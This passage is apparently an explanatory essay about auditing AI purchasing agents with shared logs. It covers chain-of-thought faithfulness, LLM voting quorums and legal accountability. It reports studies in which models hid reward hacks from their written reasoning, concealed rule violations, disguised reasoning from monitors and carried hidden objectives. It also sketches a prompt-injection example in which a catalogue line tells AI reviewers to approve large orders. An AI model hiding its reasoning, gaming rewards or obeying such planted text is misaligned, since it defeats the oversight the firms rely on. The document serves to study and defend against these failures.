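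The firms could also ask the agent to report its own lapses. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to disclose when it has broken instructions or taken shortcuts. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of that work, reports that across five tests in which the model might invent facts, it did so in about 42% of cases and admitted it in 93% of those. It also confessed falsely in about a fifth of the cases where it had invented nothing. A confession is a useful hint about where D should look, but it is still narration. It also can't reveal mistakes the model doesn't recognise, such as a misread pack size.

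### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning, also known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. This text is faithful if it names the factors that made a difference to the output and doesn't present as decisive any factor that made none. One way to find such factors is to remove them. Let $x_{-c}$ be the model's input $x$ without some factor $c$, such as the line "12 units left in stock". With the seed $r$ held fixed, $c$ made a difference if

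$$M(x, r) \neq M(x_{-c}, r).$$

Because a single seed can mislead, a careful tester repeats the comparison with many seeds and looks at how often the output changes.

A stated reason can be factually true without being faithful. A's stock may have been low when the agent wrote "Stock is low, so ordering extra", but if the model would have ordered 500 anyway, low stock was not the reason for the order.

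In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning faithfully reports what influenced their answers. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or an answer key hidden in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning would mention it. After a correction for chance switches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

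The team also trained a model in six settings that each contained an exploitable flaw. The model learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

Hints may make a model's reasoning look less faithful than it usually is, because the model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out. METR (2025) describes a Google DeepMind study which found that reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. In one experiment, a model had to solve a difficult science question while making its reasoning appear to be about another subject. Without help, neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Gemini 2.5 Pro fooled a monitor.

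Later models may be better at disguising their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, cites results from CoTControl, a benchmark that measures how well a model can control what appears in its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, which nobody knew at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. The ability to disguise reasoning doesn't show that a model does so in normal use, but it weakens the argument that a model can't help revealing its reasons on hard tasks. That argument wouldn't apply to ordering 50 parts in any case, because that isn't a hard task.

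The log may not even contain the reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning in only 11.5% of SWE-chat sessions, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the software had saved summaries. D may therefore be reading a summary of an already incomplete account.

### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

During training, a model sometimes finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it may write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. Google disclosed in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that it had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning in one training run, penalising the model when its reasoning mentioned such a plan.

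The figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from which Cheng quotes. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

- terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent;
- features typical of hacked solutions became 26% more frequent;
- the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

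In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that penalising the reasoning had caused the model to stop mentioning them. One pair of runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, but its direction fits earlier work. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that mild training pressure on the reasoning could improve an agent, but that under strong pressure the agent learned to hide its intentions. Google cites its own accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

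Anyone who had judged Google's model by the words in its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its solutions got worse. Readers of an audit log could produce a similar result without training anything themselves. A's managers might replace a model or rewrite its instructions whenever the logged reasoning looks bad. An insurer might charge less if the log contains few alarming passages. Both would be selecting for reasoning that looks clean, which an agent can produce by behaving better or by mentioning less.

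The effect on D can be estimated. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut in 20% of its runs and never mentions one that it didn't take. At the silent share from the start of Google's run, the proportion of clean-looking runs that contain a shortcut is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.112}{0.2 \times 0.112 + 0.8} \approx 2.7\%.$$

The silent share from the end gives 8.3%. The log would look cleaner because fewer runs would mention a shortcut, but a run with a clean entry would be about three times as likely to have taken one.

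A filter on reasoning can still be useful if its results aren't used to train or select models. If A's harness stopped every run whose reasoning mentioned a shortcut, shortcuts would fall from 20% of runs to 2.7% of those that went ahead. But the reasoning wouldn't mention any of the remaining shortcuts, so it wouldn't help D find them. If A then chose or trained models by how often they passed the filter, it would be applying the same kind of pressure as Google's misplaced penalty. The firms should therefore judge agents by their calls and the results, and leave tests of the reasoning's wording out of $Q$.

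### What researchers can read from activations

D might try to examine the model's activations instead of relying on its written reasons. One interpretability tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the activations whether, for example, the model is treating a statement as false. Other methods split the activations into features, patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable concept, and trace how some features influence others and eventually the output.

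Researchers have already used these tools to expose false explanations. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave the correct answer, 95. When the team asked the model how it had done this, its reply described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one, which was not the method they had traced.

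Developers now use such readings when they test new models. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes cases where the model broke rules while its activations contained representations of rule violation and concealment, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of either. The summary also mentions a sharp drop in misleading claims about the model's own actions, so a decrease in one problem doesn't necessarily mean a decrease in the other.

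Anthropic also scores these readings. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit for Claude Mythos 5.2, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect an internal state to a concrete choice by the model. For one such state, awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

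That objection is about how to validate a reading, which researchers can do in three main ways. They can check whether a probe predicts correctly on cases unlike its training data, though this shows only a correlation. A stronger test is to weaken or amplify a feature while the model runs and see whether the output changes as the reading implies. If weakening a "pack size" feature changed the order from 500 to 50, that feature contributed to the order. Rerunning Anthropic's audits with the test-awareness features suppressed would give the kind of estimate cheema wants.

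The third way is to plant the right answer beforehand. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. The result is encouraging, but it concerns one objective in one model, and the teams knew there was something to find.

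#### Whether the log should contain activations

Committing activations to the log would add little if the weights are public and the provider served the model reproducibly, because D can then recompute the activations by rerunning the model.

If the weights are secret, only the provider can do this. A digest made at the time would stop the provider from presenting more convenient numbers during a dispute, although D would also need a proof that the committed numbers came from the run in question. D would still have to interpret the numbers, because the nodes' agreement on them doesn't establish which ones concern stock levels.

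A commitment may become more valuable with time. Researchers in 2030 will probably have better tools than D has now, and they could apply them to an order from 2026 if the provider still had the old weights. So the firms might help future investigators more by contractually requiring the provider to keep those weights than by logging activations.

### Whether outputs can be verified against internal states

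Replay or a proof can confirm that an agent's output followed from its weights and input. One objection to logging the agent's reasons is that nobody can verify them against its internal states, which is difficult both practically and conceptually.

Current tools explain only part of what happens in a large model, and they require access to its internals. Researchers have checked the tools' accuracy mainly in cases where they already knew the answer. Better tools and contracts could reduce all these limits.

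The conceptual difficulty is that people may disagree about what counts as a reason. Suppose the model's input contained both the line "12 units left in stock" and a catalogue line about packs of ten. D runs the model with and without each line and gets these results:

| Stock line present | Pack-size line present | Quantity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 500 |
| no | yes | 500 |
| yes | no | 500 |
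| no | no | 50 |

Removing either line alone doesn't change the order, so by the simple test neither line made a difference. But at least one of them had to be present for the model to order 500. The written reason, "Stock is low, so ordering extra", gives one sufficient factor and omits another. Whether it is the real reason depends on how "real reason" is defined, and more data about the activations wouldn't settle that.

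The firms can settle it by agreeing on a definition. They might count a line of the input as a reason if removing it, alone or with other lines, changes the quantity. D could then test the stated reason by rerunning the model with lines removed, without looking inside it. A long input has too many combinations of lines for D to try them all, but it could try the lines that A and B argue about.

Someone might object that a reason is more than a line in the input, and that D should look for something like an intention, meaning a state that represents a goal and guides the model towards it. D would then need a theory of which states qualify. A plausible candidate would be a feature for "building up a reserve" that is active before large orders, where the model stops placing those orders if the feature is suppressed. A and D could agree on what such a feature does even if they disagree on the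 philosophical question of whether it is an intention.

Once a definition is fixed, an experiment could refute the objection. Researchers would train many models in which a known factor drives each decision, including some that give false reasons in their writing and some trained to mislead interpretability tools. A separate team that doesn't know the factors would then try to identify them from the activations. If its answers were almost always right, even for the deceptive models, investigators could verify outputs against internal states for that kind of factor. Failure would be less conclusive, because a better tool might still succeed. Work by Marks and colleagues is a small step toward such an experiment.

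### What logged reasoning is good for

Written reasoning is still useful. *CoT Monitoring* found that a model that read another model's reasoning could detect reward hacking far better than one that saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o was an effective monitor even for o3-mini, a more capable model.

If the reasoning contains an incriminating plan, D has good grounds to investigate, because a model rarely has a reason to invent one. But D learns much less from finding no such plan. Even at the start of Google's run, before the penalty had taken effect, the model's reasoning left out one hack in nine.

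The logged reasoning can also lead D to evidence that doesn't depend on the agent. Suppose the log contains the sentence "The catalogue lists packs of ten, so 50 packs is 500 units". D can check whether the catalogue contained that line on that day, then run the model again without it. If the quantity falls to 50, D has found the cause, and it no longer matters much whether the sentence was faithful.

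The shared log helps mainly by fixing when the agent's reasoning was recorded. Without a fixed record, A could wait until B demands payment and then claim that a confusing line in B's catalogue had misled the agent. If A's harness committed the reasoning to the log before it sent the order, and that reasoning mentions only low stock, A has to explain why the catalogue never came up. The model may have reacted to the line without mentioning it, so the entry doesn't disprove A's claim, but it does stop A from changing the agent's words to suit the dispute.

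This works only if the committed text is what the model wrote, so D should compare it with the provider's copy. But the provider may have given A only a summary, so the firms should find out before they sign the contract whether the provider keeps the original reasoning.

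## Shared errors: when the agents themselves are the voters

B has already shipped the order for 500 weeks by the time D examines it. The firms would rather catch such an order before it goes out, and several research groups propose having language models vote on it. In one version, seven models read a proposed order, and A's harness sends it only if five of them approve. These proposals use the terms of Byzantine fault tolerance and often its thresholds. But all seven models might misread the same catalogue, and the classical theory doesn't cover that kind of failure.

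### Fixed code and opinions

Ledger nodes run fixed code, so all correct nodes reach the same verdict given the same entry and log. This uniformity helps because a node that votes differently is probably faulty. A language model that votes on whether an order is right gives an opinion, and two models can follow every rule and still disagree. Uniformity is harmful among model voters because their agreement is little evidence that the order is right if they would all have made the same mistake.

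The firms can't simply put a model into $Q$, the test that every node applies to an entry, because $Q$ must give the same result on every node. They could make the model's output reproducible, but then the four nodes would always agree, and their agreement would amount to only one opinion. A more sensible design treats opinions as data. Each voter signs and submits its verdict, and the nodes check the signatures and count the votes. The log then proves that five voters approved the order, but the voting theorems discussed earlier imply that the count alone can't establish that the order was right.

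What the voters see also matters. A model can compare the tool call with the manager's request if it reads both, but a line of ordinary code does that more reliably. Models are more useful for questions that code can't settle, such as whether a catalogue line about packs of ten applies to this part.

### How the votes become a decision

Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe DecentLLMs, a system in which the voters grade several answers at once instead of voting on one proposal. Worker models each answer a question. Evaluator models then give every answer five marks out of 20, for instance for factual accuracy and for following the instructions. To combine the marks $a_1, \dots, a_n$ that one answer received, the system finds their geometric median, the point $z$ that minimises

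$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \|z - a_k\|.$$

One extreme mark can shift an average a lot, but the geometric median stays near the majority if most marks lie close together. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly. Jo and Park compare this with 64 for a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a simple majority, but they did not run either quorum protocol. They assumed that a quorum would accept an answer about a third or half of the way down the ranking. The comparison therefore shows that top-ranked answers were more often correct than lower-ranked ones, but not that real quorums would do this badly.

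Jo and Park also added malicious evaluators that gave full marks to a malicious worker and zero to everyone else. With eight honest evaluators, a correct answer still won when there were six malicious evaluators but lost when there were seven, although seven out of fifteen is a minority. The malicious answer was easy to recognise because it contained advertisements and altered numbers. Honest mistakes were harder to spot. One honest worker's wrong answer scored 83.0, ahead of correct answers that scored 80.4 and 55.6, and two of the eight honest evaluators gave it full marks. A median limits the influence of outliers, but it can't correct a mistake that most evaluators share.

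Another approach gives more influence to voters that are sure of themselves. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*, call their version CP-WBFT. Every voter states an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and switches to a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then picks the answer $r$ with the highest average confidence,

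$$R = \arg\max_r \frac{1}{|A_r|} \sum_{i \in A_r} C_i,$$

where $A_r$ is the set of voters that support $r$ and $C_i$ is voter $i$'s confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties. In one arithmetic problem, six voters answered 18 with a confidence of 0.005 each, one answered 6 with a confidence of 0.656, and the group correctly chose 6.

CP-WBFT raised accuracy to 100% with six "Byzantine" voters out of seven when a small classifier read the confidence from each model's activations and all seven voters could communicate. This doesn't contradict the classical limit of fewer than one third, because that limit covers voters that send false information, and the six were weaker models that sent their real confidence scores. Each task also had only ten questions, which the team had picked because strong models tended to answer them correctly and weak ones didn't.

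*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the rule with one dishonest voter in seven, which gave a weak model's answers and always claimed a confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, the voters' average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% after they exchanged answers, because the formula lets a single voter at 1.0 outrank any number of voters at 0.9. Reading the activations wouldn't help if the dishonest voter's owner could report the reading without proving it genuine.

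Lee and colleagues propose that each voter score the answers it receives and ignore the lowest-scoring ones, regardless of how confident the senders claim to be. In the same test, accuracy stayed at about 69.5%. In a mathematics competition test, four voters running GPT-5.6-sol started with every answer correct and faced three liars. Their accuracy fell to 10% under CP-WBFT and to 93% under the new rule. With seven voters and six rounds, the new rule needs 91 model calls per question. Lee and colleagues concede that an overconfident voter can give correct answers low scores and stay wrong.

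DecentLLMs and CP-WBFT choose between answers, while A needs a decision about whether an action may go ahead. He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, designed a system for that purpose, intended for agents that change cloud infrastructure. The agent submits the change it wants to make, along with its evidence. Fixed rules estimate how much damage the change could do, and the system selects two, four or seven voters accordingly. The voters come from different model families and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. The change passes if

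$$\sum_{i \text{ approves}} w_i c_i \ge \tau,$$

where $w_i$ reflects the voter's record in the field, $c_i$ is its confidence, and the threshold $\tau$ rises with the risk. The system calibrates the confidence against each voter's past performance, so a voter can't gain influence just by claiming to be certain. A confident rejection from certain roles blocks the change outright. Only a separate program, which checks the signed votes, has the credentials to carry it out.

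The team tested this on 500 invented changes, such as scaling up a service or deleting old backups:

| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing model itself | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A quorum of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| The full system without the veto | 3.7% | 2.6% |
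| The full system with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

The quorum of copies did no better than one model, although the two tests may have used different models. The full system approved an unsafe change in about two of 600 trials, and its median delay for the riskiest changes was about four seconds. That is a large improvement, but He and Yu wrote both the hazards and the roles. For example, one hazard was the deletion of the only usable backup, and one role was to check backups, whereas real mistakes may not match a reviewer's role so closely.

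### What f means for a learned model

The classical theorem guarantees agreement if at most f nodes are Byzantine, even if all f conspire. Their failures don't have to be independent, because the proof only counts overlapping votes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* wrongly states that the classical theory assumes independent failures. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, published a month later, He and Yu correctly note that it doesn't.

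Independence usually matters when someone has to justify the choice of f. Suppose each of the four ledger nodes has a 1% chance of becoming Byzantine in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that two or more nodes fail is about 0.06%, so f = 1 looks safe. If the 1% comes from a bug in software that all four nodes run, that chance is 1%, about seventeen times as high. The theorem is the same, but the firms have much less reason to believe that its condition holds when the nodes share the bug.

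When the voters are learned models, the firms also have to decide what counts as a failure. A voter can prove its identity, reply on time, sign only once and still approve the order for 500 because it misread the pack size. He and Yu call this an epistemic fault. If the firms count it as Byzantine, the number of faulty voters depends on the order in front of them. All seven may misread a confusing order and none a clear one, so a fixed f is not very informative about the voters. If the firms don't count it, the voters can satisfy the bound and still approve the wrong order. He and Yu don't count it as Byzantine and introduce a separate limit for such mistakes.

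An attacker can exploit this without breaking into any voter's computer. If someone at B adds an instruction to the catalogue for AI reviewers to approve large orders, every voter that reads the catalogue receives it. This attack, called indirect prompt injection, could change the votes of several rule-following voters at once while f stays at zero.

### Evidence that errors coincide

The same problem arose in ordinary software, where engineers hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write versions of a program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of those inputs, far more than if failures had been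 independent, because separate authors had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

Language models may have even more in common, since many learn from overlapping text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models also shared errors across companies.

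Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single voter. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer. But when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

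Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help seems too strong. The vote beat eleven of the fifteen models, even though it included models that scored as low as 57.7%, and nobody could have been sure which model was best until the answers were marked. Still, the fifteen models averaged about 75%, and fifteen voters with that average and independent errors would have reached a correct majority about 98% of the time, well above what the actual vote achieved.

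Some of the hardest questions also show that models can share errors because they lack the same information. Two asked about an official resolution whose text wasn't in the prompt, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. At most one of the fifteen models answered each of these correctly, and adding more voters without the missing information wouldn't help.

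### Choosing a threshold

He and Yu work out how many approvals a group of voters should require when some of them may be wrong together. Suppose there are N voters and an order needs q approvals. Three numbers describe what can go wrong:

- f is the largest number of Byzantine voters, which may sign anything or nothing.
- e is the largest number of rule-following voters that approve the same wrong order.
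- u is the largest number of rule-following voters whose votes can't be used for a right order, because they reject it, abstain, reply too late or misclassify it.

A wrong order can collect at most f approvals from Byzantine voters and e from mistaken ones. To keep it from passing (Theorem 6.1), the threshold must satisfy

$$q > f + e.$$

Two conflicting orders must not both pass at the same position in the log. The overlap argument for ledger nodes applies here too, so Theorem 6.2 requires

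$$2q - N > f, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{N+f}{2}.$$

This condition doesn't depend on how many voters are mistaken, because a voter that follows the rules signs only one order per position, even if it picks the wrong one.

Finally, a right order must be able to pass even if the Byzantine voters withhold their votes and u others are unusable. Theorem 6.3 gives the limit

$$q \le N - f - u.$$

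Theorem 6.4 combines the three conditions, so a threshold works only if

$$\max\left(f+e,\ \frac{N+f}{2}\right) < q \le N-f-u.$$

With seven voters, one of which may be Byzantine, the overlap condition requires q to be more than 4. If e = 2 and u = 1, a wrong order can receive three approvals and a right order is guaranteed five, so q = 5 is the only threshold that works. If e = 5, a wrong order can receive six approvals, so q would have to be 7. But no threshold works in this case, even if u = 0, because a Byzantine voter can withhold its approval and leave a right order with only six.

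These are the thresholds that work for seven voters and f = 1:

| Voters wrong together (e) | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 5 or 6 | 5 | none |
| 4 | 6 | none | none |
| 5 or 6 | none | none | none |

To be cautious, the firms could treat mistaken voters as Byzantine. The classical rule would then require 3(f + e) + 1 voters, or ten for f = 1 Byzantine voter and e = 2 mistaken ones. With separate limits for the two kinds of voter, they need only seven, because a mistaken voter can help approve a wrong order but can't split the log.

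The figures in He and Yu's example are invented, with e = 5 representing seven copies of one model and e = 2 a mixture of three model families. To find the real numbers, the firms would have to show their voters many orders that the firms already know to be right or wrong, and count how many voters fail together on each one. The limits also hold only with some probability. If the firms accept a 5% chance of exceeding e and a 5% chance of exceeding u, there is at least a 90% chance that neither limit is exceeded.

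It is hard to show this way that a risk is very small. Suppose the firms test 500 wrong orders and never see more than two voters approve the same one. At 95% confidence, the true rate at which three or more voters approve a wrong order could still be as high as 0.6%. That might be acceptable to a buyer of cheap parts, but it is far higher than one in a million. The test also covers only orders like those in the sample. Somebody at A who chooses which orders to submit can look for the rare ones that fool the voters.

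### Why copies don't lower the risk

It might seem that the firms could reduce the risk by adding voters. Theorem 5.3 shows why copies of the same model can't push it below a certain floor. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be an event in which every copy approves the same wrong order, and suppose there are enough copies to meet the threshold. Whenever $\mathcal{C}$ happens, the wrong order passes. Therefore

$$P(\text{a wrong order passes}) \ge P(\mathcal{C}).$$

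If a certain catalogue layout makes the model misread pack sizes, and 1% of orders involve that layout, at least 1% of orders will be wrong and still pass. This minimum is the same with seven copies or seven hundred, even if the vote must be unanimous. Adding copies can reduce only the random mistakes that a copy makes on one run but not another.

Even slight dependence can ruin an ambitious target. *The Six Sigma Agent*, a 2026 proposal for reliable business agents, aims for 3.4 errors per million by having several models do each step and taking the most common answer. Suppose every model is wrong 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 13 models is wrong only about once in a million steps, which meets the target. Now suppose that in 1% of steps all the models succeed or fail together, while in the other 99% they err independently. The correlation between any two models'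 errors is then only 0.01, but the majority is wrong in at least

$$0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.0005$$

of all steps. That is 5 in 10,000, about 150 times the target, and more voters can't bring it down. To meet the target under this pattern, the correlation would have to be below about 0.00007. At a correlation of 0.99, the vote would be wrong in nearly 5% of steps, which is hardly better than asking one model.

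The result depends on the pattern of errors. As He and Yu point out, two groups of voters can have the same error rates and the same correlation between pairs, but very different chances that many of them fail at once. The firms should therefore measure how often five of their seven voters are wrong together instead of trying to infer it from an average correlation.

### Different models, tools and evidence

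The floor applies only if one group of copies can reach the threshold alone. With q = 5 and one possible Byzantine voter, the firms could limit each model to three copies. If all three copies of a model approve a wrong order and the Byzantine voter does too, the order has four approvals, one too few.

Choosing different models isn't enough, however, if they all read the same evidence. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026), He and Yu count how many separate faults it takes to affect enough voters to approve an action. A fault might be a bad database, a corrupted document or a defect in one model. If an action needs three approvals out of five and three of the voters use the same outdated data feed, the count is one. Two voters that query different services may also share a fault, since both services may draw on one database.

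The firms' seven voters, five of whom must approve, could have these counts:

| Voters | Causes that have to fail |
|---|---|
| Seven different models that all rely on B's catalogue | 1 |
| Seven copies of one model, with three, two and two of them using separate sources | 1 |
| Three model families with three, two and two voters, and three separate sources divided the same way | 2 |

In the middle row, a defect in the model could affect all seven voters. If the firms left model defects off their list of causes, the count would rise to two without making anyone safer. The count therefore depends on how thoroughly the firms have looked for common causes. Finding another common cause can only lower the count or leave it unchanged.

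The count also doesn't predict how often the vote will fail, because a voter that reads a bad document may notice the problem. He and Yu prove that an unsafe approval requires at least as many failures as the count, provided that the list of causes is complete and every wrong approval traces back to a cause on it. They also prove that adding voters never raises the count while the threshold stays the same, since any five voters who could approve an order before can still do so. To raise the count, the firms have to replace shared sources or change the rule.

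For A's order, the most useful separate source is the manager's signed request. The request is for 50, and nothing in B's catalogue can alter it. A voter that compares the request with the tool call would probably reject the order, but if the other six voters rely on the catalogue, they can outvote that voter. Giving that voter a veto solves this. Removing the veto from Semantic Quorum Assurance raised unsafe approvals from 0.3% to 3.7%. But a voter with a veto can also block a correct order by mistake. When the check is as simple as comparing two numbers, the firms should leave it to ordinary code in $Q$ and use model voters for the rest.

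Using different models as voters helps when their errors differ. In a simulation based on the votes from their infrastructure test, He and Yu varied how strongly the voters' failures were correlated. The full system approved 0.1% of unsafe changes with no correlation, 0.8% with a correlation of 0.5, and 8.4% when the failures were fully correlated. Moderate correlation may therefore be tolerable unless someone needs a one-in-a-million guarantee.

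Knowing which companies supplied the models is a poor guide to how much dependence remains. When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same answers, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strongest models resembled one another, whichever company had made them. The firms could add weaker models for variety, but these make more mistakes and may reject more correct orders, which raises u. They would therefore have to measure whether a mixed group is better, and the result can change when a supplier updates its model. He and Yu recommend repeating the measurement after every such update and typically every 30 days.

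The shared log can supply some of the data. If each signed vote names the model version and includes a digest of the evidence it used, D can later count how many voters approved each wrong order and check whether they relied on the same document. D has to learn which orders were wrong from another source, such as the manager's request or B's signed copy of the order.

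## Responsibility: what a log can prove in a dispute

D may establish that A's agent ordered 500 units and still not know who must pay for the 450 surplus units. Settling that requires accountability, which means that an outsider can work out whether somebody broke a rule or a contract and who must answer for it. Non-repudiation is narrower, since it only keeps the owner of a key from credibly denying a signature. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format that offers non-repudiation through an optional signature with the agent's own key.

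### From a signature to a person

Signed votes can expose a ledger node that broke the consensus protocol, but A's node broke nothing. Suppose B produces the order for 500 with A's valid signature on it. To trace the order to someone who must answer for it, D has to take five steps:

1. From the signature to a key. Anyone with the public key can check this, including every ledger node.
2. From the key to the agent. An employee or another program at A may have used the key. D needs the access records of the system that stores it, and A writes those.
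3. From the agent to its operator. A certificate, or a contract in which the firms exchanged keys, has to tie the key to company A.
4. From the operator to a person who authorised the order. D needs the manager's approval, with the quantity in it.
5. From that person to the power to authorise. At $20 a part, the order cost $10,000. If A lets its managers spend only $5,000, the limit is in A's internal rules, which B may never have seen.

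The third step can't end at the agent, because the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic signatures and related services, defines a signatory as "a natural person". A company uses an electronic seal instead, so a seal from A's harness would tie the order to A without identifying anyone who works there. Even a personal certificate may show only a pseudonym, according to the consolidated text from the law firm Osborne Clarke.

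For the fourth step, Zhao and colleagues examined a draft standard from an Internet Engineering Task Force working group. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the quantity. A log with only those fields could show that the manager approved an order, but not whether it was for 50 or 500. No approval record would show what the manager understood.

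A may still have to pay even if the approval is missing. Under the common-law doctrine of apparent authority, someone who exceeds their instructions can still bind a firm if the firm's own conduct gave the other side good reason to believe they had permission. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so a court might apply the doctrine only by analogy. If the log shows thirty earlier orders of about 500 units under the same key, and A paid for all of them, B has a good argument that the agent appeared to have permission. If the earlier orders were for about 50 units, the log helps A. The log's order and integrity matter because they help establish what B could have known on the day of the disputed order.

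Neely (2026) reports in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that an Australian parliamentary committee wants the law to be able to hold people and companies accountable for tasks they give to AI agents. Such a rule would keep A from blaming the software, but A and B could still argue over which of them should bear the loss.

### Delegation between firms

Suppose A's agent asks B's agent to get the parts to A by Friday. B's agent books a night truck from C for $3,000 and tells C's agent to bill A. The log contains the request, the booking and C's acceptance, all with valid signatures, but A refuses to pay. The firms agree on which messages were sent but disagree about whether A had allowed B's agent to spend A's money, how much it could spend, and whether it needed to ask first.

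They could have recorded this beforehand as a chain of signed grants. A's manager lets A's agent spend up to $12,000, and A's agent lets B's agent book transport for up to $500. Each grant contains the digest of the one above it. The ledger nodes can then check in $Q$ that no grant exceeds the one above it and that the booking fits within the last grant. The $3,000 booking would fail this check, and if C waits for the log before it sends a truck, there is no bill to dispute. But the nodes can't check whether the manager had the power to sign the first grant, or decide whether a loosely worded grant, such as "arrange delivery", covers a night truck.

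Current formats may omit these limits. In Sharif's format, a delegation entry must name the receiving agent, state how thoroughly its identity was verified, and include a digest of the task, but constraints are optional. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the information each participant in a purchase received. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that this record doesn't help when an agent buys something its user never approved. Zhao and colleagues leave responsibility across chains of delegating agents to future work.

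### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. It doesn't require a blockchain or even a hash chain. Sharif writes that Article 12(2) requires logs to conform to recognised standards, but that requirement comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal and isn't in the adopted article.

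The duty doesn't apply yet. Sharif gives its date as 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed it. The official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets two new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the laws in Annex I, such as toys and medical devices.

Most systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

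A's purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list buying parts. If A used an agent to screen job applicants, Article 12 would apply to that agent, and A's supplier would have to decide what to log. Technical standards should eventually help suppliers decide. According to Zhao and colleagues, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, reached its current final-draft stage on 28 August 2026, and a European logging standard was still awaiting approval in September.

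### What courts presume about a qualified ledger

Since May 2024, eIDAS has also covered electronic ledgers. *Article 45k Legal effects of electronic ledgers* (Better Regulation, 2024) gives records in a "qualified" ledger a presumption of "their unique and accurate sequential chronological ordering and of their integrity". A court would therefore normally assume both unless someone disproved them.

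The presumption closely matches what consensus and hash chains establish, and it doesn't cover whether the records are true. A court would presume that "ordered 50" came before the entry at position 813 and that nobody had changed it since. B could still try to prove that the order was for 500.

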